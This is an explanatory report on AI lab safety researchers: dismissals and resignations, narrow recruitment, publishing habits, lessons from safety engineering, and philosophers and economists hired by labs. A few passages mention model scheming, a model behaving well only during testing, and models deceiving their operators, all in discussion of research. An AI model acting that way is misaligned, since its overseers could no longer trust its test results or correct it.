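Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee who worries about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But the dismissals could discourage other staff, whatever the reason for them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to work and speak as they had before. If staff don't know which conversations with outside experts are allowed, the cautious ones may avoid them all.

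OpenAI has also broken up its Preparedness team, which studied how the company's models might cause a catastrophe, and divided the work among other groups. Brockman said this would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development, according to CTech. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team that autumn, argued for a more fundamental change in which AI labs would operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

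### Why eight researchers joined and left

On October 5, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarised the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. According to the summary, the eight knew about the risks of AI before they joined, and for some the danger was a reason to take the job, but their trust in the companies and their leaders later changed.

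Coxon found that his work felt much like other mathematical research, and he assumed he could let other people deal with the larger questions. He decided to leave after a conversation about Anthropic's research plans for the next year. Some of those involved no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time, but they planned to continue.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, often heard colleagues argue that the company should first gain power and then use it to do good. He called this a moral debt, because the company took risks immediately and could keep postponing the good it had promised. When he pressed for change, he found that leaders listened carefully and agreed with him but did nothing.

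Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic and later left there too. He thought that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks, and that Anthropic emphasised them and used its rivals' irresponsibility as a reason to keep racing. Others had different reasons for leaving. Some objected to military work, and Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Miles Brundage left and then founded an organisation that audits AI companies.

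These accounts explain how someone can join a lab to make AI safer and later decide that the job is making things worse. But the magazine interviewed only people who had left. Colleagues who shared their worries but stayed, perhaps because they had won an argument, might describe the same leaders more favourably.

### When the most worried people leave

Resignations can make a company less cautious even if they draw attention to a problem. When the most worried researchers leave, those who remain are less worried on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. The company also loses the people most likely to object to its next decision.

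OpenAI's record comes closest to showing this. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Nolan (2025). This is one former employee's estimate, and it doesn't cover the views of people who stayed or were hired later. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July letter, so the company still had worried staff after the departures.

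Marks's remark about senior employees also counts against the simple explanation that Anthropic's most worried people steadily left, since one might then expect the longest-serving staff to be the calmest. But many senior people helped found the company because they were worried, and may have started out far more concerned than later recruits. No lab is known to have published repeated surveys of its staff's views, so the labs' published records can't settle the question. Departures from one lab may also increase concern at another, as when Jan Leike left OpenAI to continue his safety work at Anthropic.

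### Background, scarcity or events?

Differences between companies suggest background matters. Staff at all the labs had heard about the Hugging Face breach, but Anthropic's employees signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism and asks recruits about their values. But its chief executive also signed, which may have made signing feel safer for employees.

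The signatories had varied backgrounds and included the physicist Jared Kaplan, the informatics medallist Alex Wei and Joe Carlsmith, who came from an effective altruist funder. The list doesn't record degrees or medals, so we can't tell from it whether people from any of these backgrounds were more likely to sign. The three people OpenAI dismissed had all worked on AI safety or policy before they took their latest jobs there, so they probably didn't acquire their concerns at the company.

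Events explain why so many people acted in 2026 better than background does, since the staff's education had not suddenly changed. The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and one signatory at Meta called the breach an undeniable warning sign. Researchers had also watched AI take over more of their own work, and the head of pretraining at Anthropic wrote that models were doing more of it every month.

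The scarcity of researchers probably explains why executives responded, but it can't explain what the researchers wanted. The scarcity also may not last. Coxon fears that a coming generation of models will have research ideas as good as those of the people who now direct them. If that happens, labs will need fewer researchers, and a threat to resign will worry executives much less.

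## Does a narrow intake leave gaps in the research?

Lab researchers have pressed their employers to take AI risk seriously, but they may miss risks that people with other training would notice. People who studied the same subjects, attended the same fellowships and have the same friends may choose similar problems, trust similar evidence and overlook what other fields already know. Critics say safety research ignores the harm AI does now, avoids peer review, and neglects social science and safety engineering. The evidence best supports the first of these claims, and the other two are only partly true.

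Most of this evidence covers safety research as a whole, including work at universities. It is relevant to the labs because they recruit from that field, partly through fellowships such as MATS.

### Present harms

Most researchers who study the harm AI already causes belong to AI ethics, a separate field from AI safety. It covers unfair automated decisions, privacy and working conditions, and overlaps heavily with "responsible AI" work inside companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* to see how connected the two fields were. They took 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 labs and individual researchers.

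A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it dealt with the other field's arguments and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both counted as "disengaged". Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined ideas without engaging with the other field's arguments, 59 did both, and 32 mostly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field.

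Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. Their scores matched the model's only moderately until they read its explanations and revised some of their own, so the labels on individual papers are not very reliable. "Disengaged" also sounds worse than it is, because a paper about bugs in a neural network has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. Part of the gap comes from how they collected the papers, since ethics conferences mostly accept papers on ethics.

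Racial disparity, facial recognition and people's ability to challenge automated decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, while catastrophic risk appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Only ethics papers discussed involving affected people in designing a system.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also tend not to work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If people in two groups of similar size chose partners at random, the figure would be about half. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so much of the contact could be lost if a few people changed jobs. But 51% of the same authors used terms from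 both fields, so many researchers know something of both.

This separation can cause practical problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have missed this bias and considered the model improved.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for counting any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. This would remove the boundary between safety research and work on bias or privacy, so that work would compete for attention on its merits. The definition wouldn't settle how to divide a budget, though, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would still want to spend most of the money on preventing that.

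The labs have done some research on present harms. Anthropic's societal impacts team has studied discrimination, elections and the persuasiveness of AI. But according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, the team had only nine people when the company had more than 2,000 employees.

Safety researchers can also reply that work on distant risks has produced methods that help with current systems, the best known being reinforcement learning from human feedback. Of the 59 papers that seriously combined the two fields, 15 dealt with reward modelling, in which developers train a model to score answers as people would. Such papers often apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values an AI system should follow. They support the reply, but they are only 15 of the more than 3,500 papers in the collection.

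### Peer review, forums and preprints

Many safety researchers publish first on the web forum LessWrong, on its more selective offshoot the Alignment Forum, or as preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who co-wrote the interview study with Field, has asked people outside academia why they don't submit to conferences. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. Those who gave the first answer came close to admitting the charge of insularity.

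Publishing this way has drawbacks. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods. Other critics have compared research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language studies of 50 years ago. They argue that in both cases a close group of researchers was prone to see what it expected.

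The usual defence of publishing without peer review is that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, as overworked reviewers increasingly pass papers to ChatGPT.

Academics were slow to take the subject seriously, too. Krueger said that until quite recently most of them dismissed work on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety researchers could hardly have relied on reviewers who thought the subject was silly. This explains why the forums began, but it is a weaker explanation of why researchers still depend on them,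 since Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

Much safety research goes through peer review. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 conference papers purely on safety, almost as many as the 2,959 purely on ethics. Their definition was broad, so some authors may have no connection with the forums or the labs. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints to cover the field. The share of safety research that never reaches a reviewer is unknown.

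Peer review also does less than its defenders want, because reviewers seldom repeat a paper's experiments. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten safety papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample was tiny, one person judged it, and it included no ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, so it doesn't show that safety research is worse than the rest of the field. Replications also usually come after publication, so a paper can cite one only if its authors arranged it beforehand.

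The proposed norms would require researchers making any major safety claim to commission at least one independent team to try to prove them wrong. They would also have to announce their hypotheses in advance and report failed experiments. A lab could keep dangerous details secret, but it would have to list what it was withholding and explain why. These rules would catch more mistakes than forum comments do, but they would make publication even slower, and a lab that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals.

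Some distortions come from the companies and have little to do with who they hire. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field, so Transformer has no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's insularity.

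### What safety engineers would add

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) used industrial disasters to identify what AI developers overlook. Their central point is that a system can fail even when every part works as designed. Investigators of the Chernobyl nuclear accident found no single component to blame, because the disaster arose from how the parts and the operators interacted. Similarly, a model that passes every test may still cause harm once a hospital or a bank starts using it.

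One American healthcare model, for example, measured how ill patients were by how much their care had cost in the past. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed the problem even though they had worried about bias.

Other lessons are about organisations. When risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates could badly damage the bank, they changed the assumptions in their model. Interest rates then rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the test. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting a safety test after its model fails.

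Safety engineers have several ways to prevent this. In a "premortem", a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the likely reasons, which makes it easier to voice doubts. In an "assurance case", a company sets out exactly what it claims about a system's safety, the evidence for each claim and who is responsible for challenging it. Companies can also agree in advance what result would stop a launch. Large technology platforms already do something similar for outages, by setting a limit on how much a service may fail before new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the limit, but they have to explain why afterwards.

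Some safety researchers have adapted assurance cases, a method from safety engineering, to AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering is increasingly popular, but they object to it because they think it draws the field's boundary in the wrong place.

Engineering precedents also have limits. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they have long records of real flights. *Epistemic Norms* points out that nobody has comparable data on advanced AI. It also notes that a model might behave well only during testing, a problem nuclear engineers largely don't face. Kroll and colleagues decline to consider risks from hypothetical future systems. They can teach the labs a good deal about running a dangerous operation, but much less about handling a model that tries to deceive its operators.

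### Philosophers and economists at the labs

The labs have recently hired more people from the humanities and social sciences. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) and The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* name most of the philosophers below. The economists include three whose moves made news earlier in 2026.

| Lab | Philosophers | Economists |
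|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Jackson Kernion, Harvey Lederman, Ben Levinstein | Chad Jones, Anton Korinek |
| Google DeepMind | Adam Bales, Iason Gabriel, Julia Haas, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini, Henry Shevlin | Alexander Imas |
| OpenAI | None named | Ronnie Chatterji |

The list is certainly incomplete. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in June 2026 that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). But philosophers are still a very small group there. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, so the five named philosophers would be fewer than two in every thousand, and even 30 would be only 1%. The share has probably fallen since the early count of Anthropic's technical staff, which included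 two people with philosophy PhDs.

Kagan warns in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* that the supposed boom in jobs for philosophers is less clear than news reports suggest. Some of the work is part-time. The philosopher Samuel Elgin described his work in a comment on the Daily Nous list. He gives AI models moral dilemmas, argues with them about their answers and sends the company an assessment of their reasoning, but he has no part in building the models.

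### Setting priorities or advising?

Philosophers have the most direct influence when they work on a model's behaviour. Carlsmith works on Claude's character at Anthropic, and Lederman said he was joining to work on "alignment and character". Their decisions could affect every conversation with Claude.

The economists' work is further from the models. Imas, DeepMind's director of AGI economics, studies jobs and the distribution of wealth, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026). Being on Shane Legg's team gives him access to a founder, but his research concerns what happens after someone builds a powerful system. Economists and other social scientists also work at the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company learns and to work with outsiders to address the risks.

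Scholars occasionally reach senior management. Jasjeet Sekhon, a former professor at Harvard and Yale, became DeepMind's chief strategy officer, according to CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. But he had also been chief scientist at Bridgewater, an investment firm, so DeepMind may have wanted his business experience as much as his scholarship.

Apart from those who work on character, most of these people seem to advise the labs or inform the public, while other staff decide which models to train. There is no well-known case of a lab delaying a model because one of its philosophers or economists objected. Such a case might never become public, but without a known example it is hard to dismiss the suspicion of "ethics-washing" that The Week describes.

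Companies can also benefit from what their own research finds. Jewish World Review describes a Google report that found AI was helping workers instead of replacing them. The report may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether Google would have published a less convenient study. Clark says Anthropic's research is useful even when its findings are negative.

Appointing a critic doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect on a group when the disagreement wasn't sincere or the others treated it as a formality. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers with the right expertise had repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but they couldn't stop the launch.

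### Do more varied teams do better research?

No known study from AI research shows that varied teams produce safer systems. Kroll and colleagues think varied teams should, because people with different backgrounds notice different hazards. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood and is often less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable. Black engineers, who make up 5% of engineers in the United States, did much of the work that brought it to official attention in 2021. The example is persuasive, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the link between diversity and safety needs more study, because most research on diversity measures productivity or profit.

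The evidence from AI is mainly about citations. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that, in language processing and library science, papers by mixed-gender teams gradually gained more citations on average than papers by single-gender teams. Teams in which one gender made up 5% to 15% of the authors were cited most. A team needs at least seven authors to have a minority that small, so the result may partly reflect the advantages of large teams. The analysis also didn't account for the authors' experience or publication records.

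*Decoding Patterns of Data Generation Teams for Clinical and Scientific Success* (2025) examines 1,699 teams that published datasets. Teams with more women tended to have more scientific impact, as did racially diverse teams. But teams with a higher share of Asian, Black and Hispanic members had fewer citations, possibly because of bias in publishing. These are correlations, and a much-cited paper can still be wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality* (2025) describes women's effect on code quality in mixed-gender AI teams as "largely unexplored".

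Research on other workplaces is only slightly more helpful. In their review, Jackson and Chung found both benefits and drawbacks in mixed workforces, but few of the companies studied would have faced a problem like controlling a system more capable than its makers.

A lab could test the idea more directly by planting known flaws in a model and randomly assigning its staff to single-field or mixed-field teams to look for them. If the mixed teams found more flaws, or different ones, that would be evidence for hiring more widely.

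Such a test would need to vary people's training and beliefs as well as their gender and race. MATS mentors, for example, were more likely to shortlist applicants who agreed with MATS's ranking of AI risks. A programme that selected people this way could recruit equally from every country and still end up with researchers who worry about the same risks.
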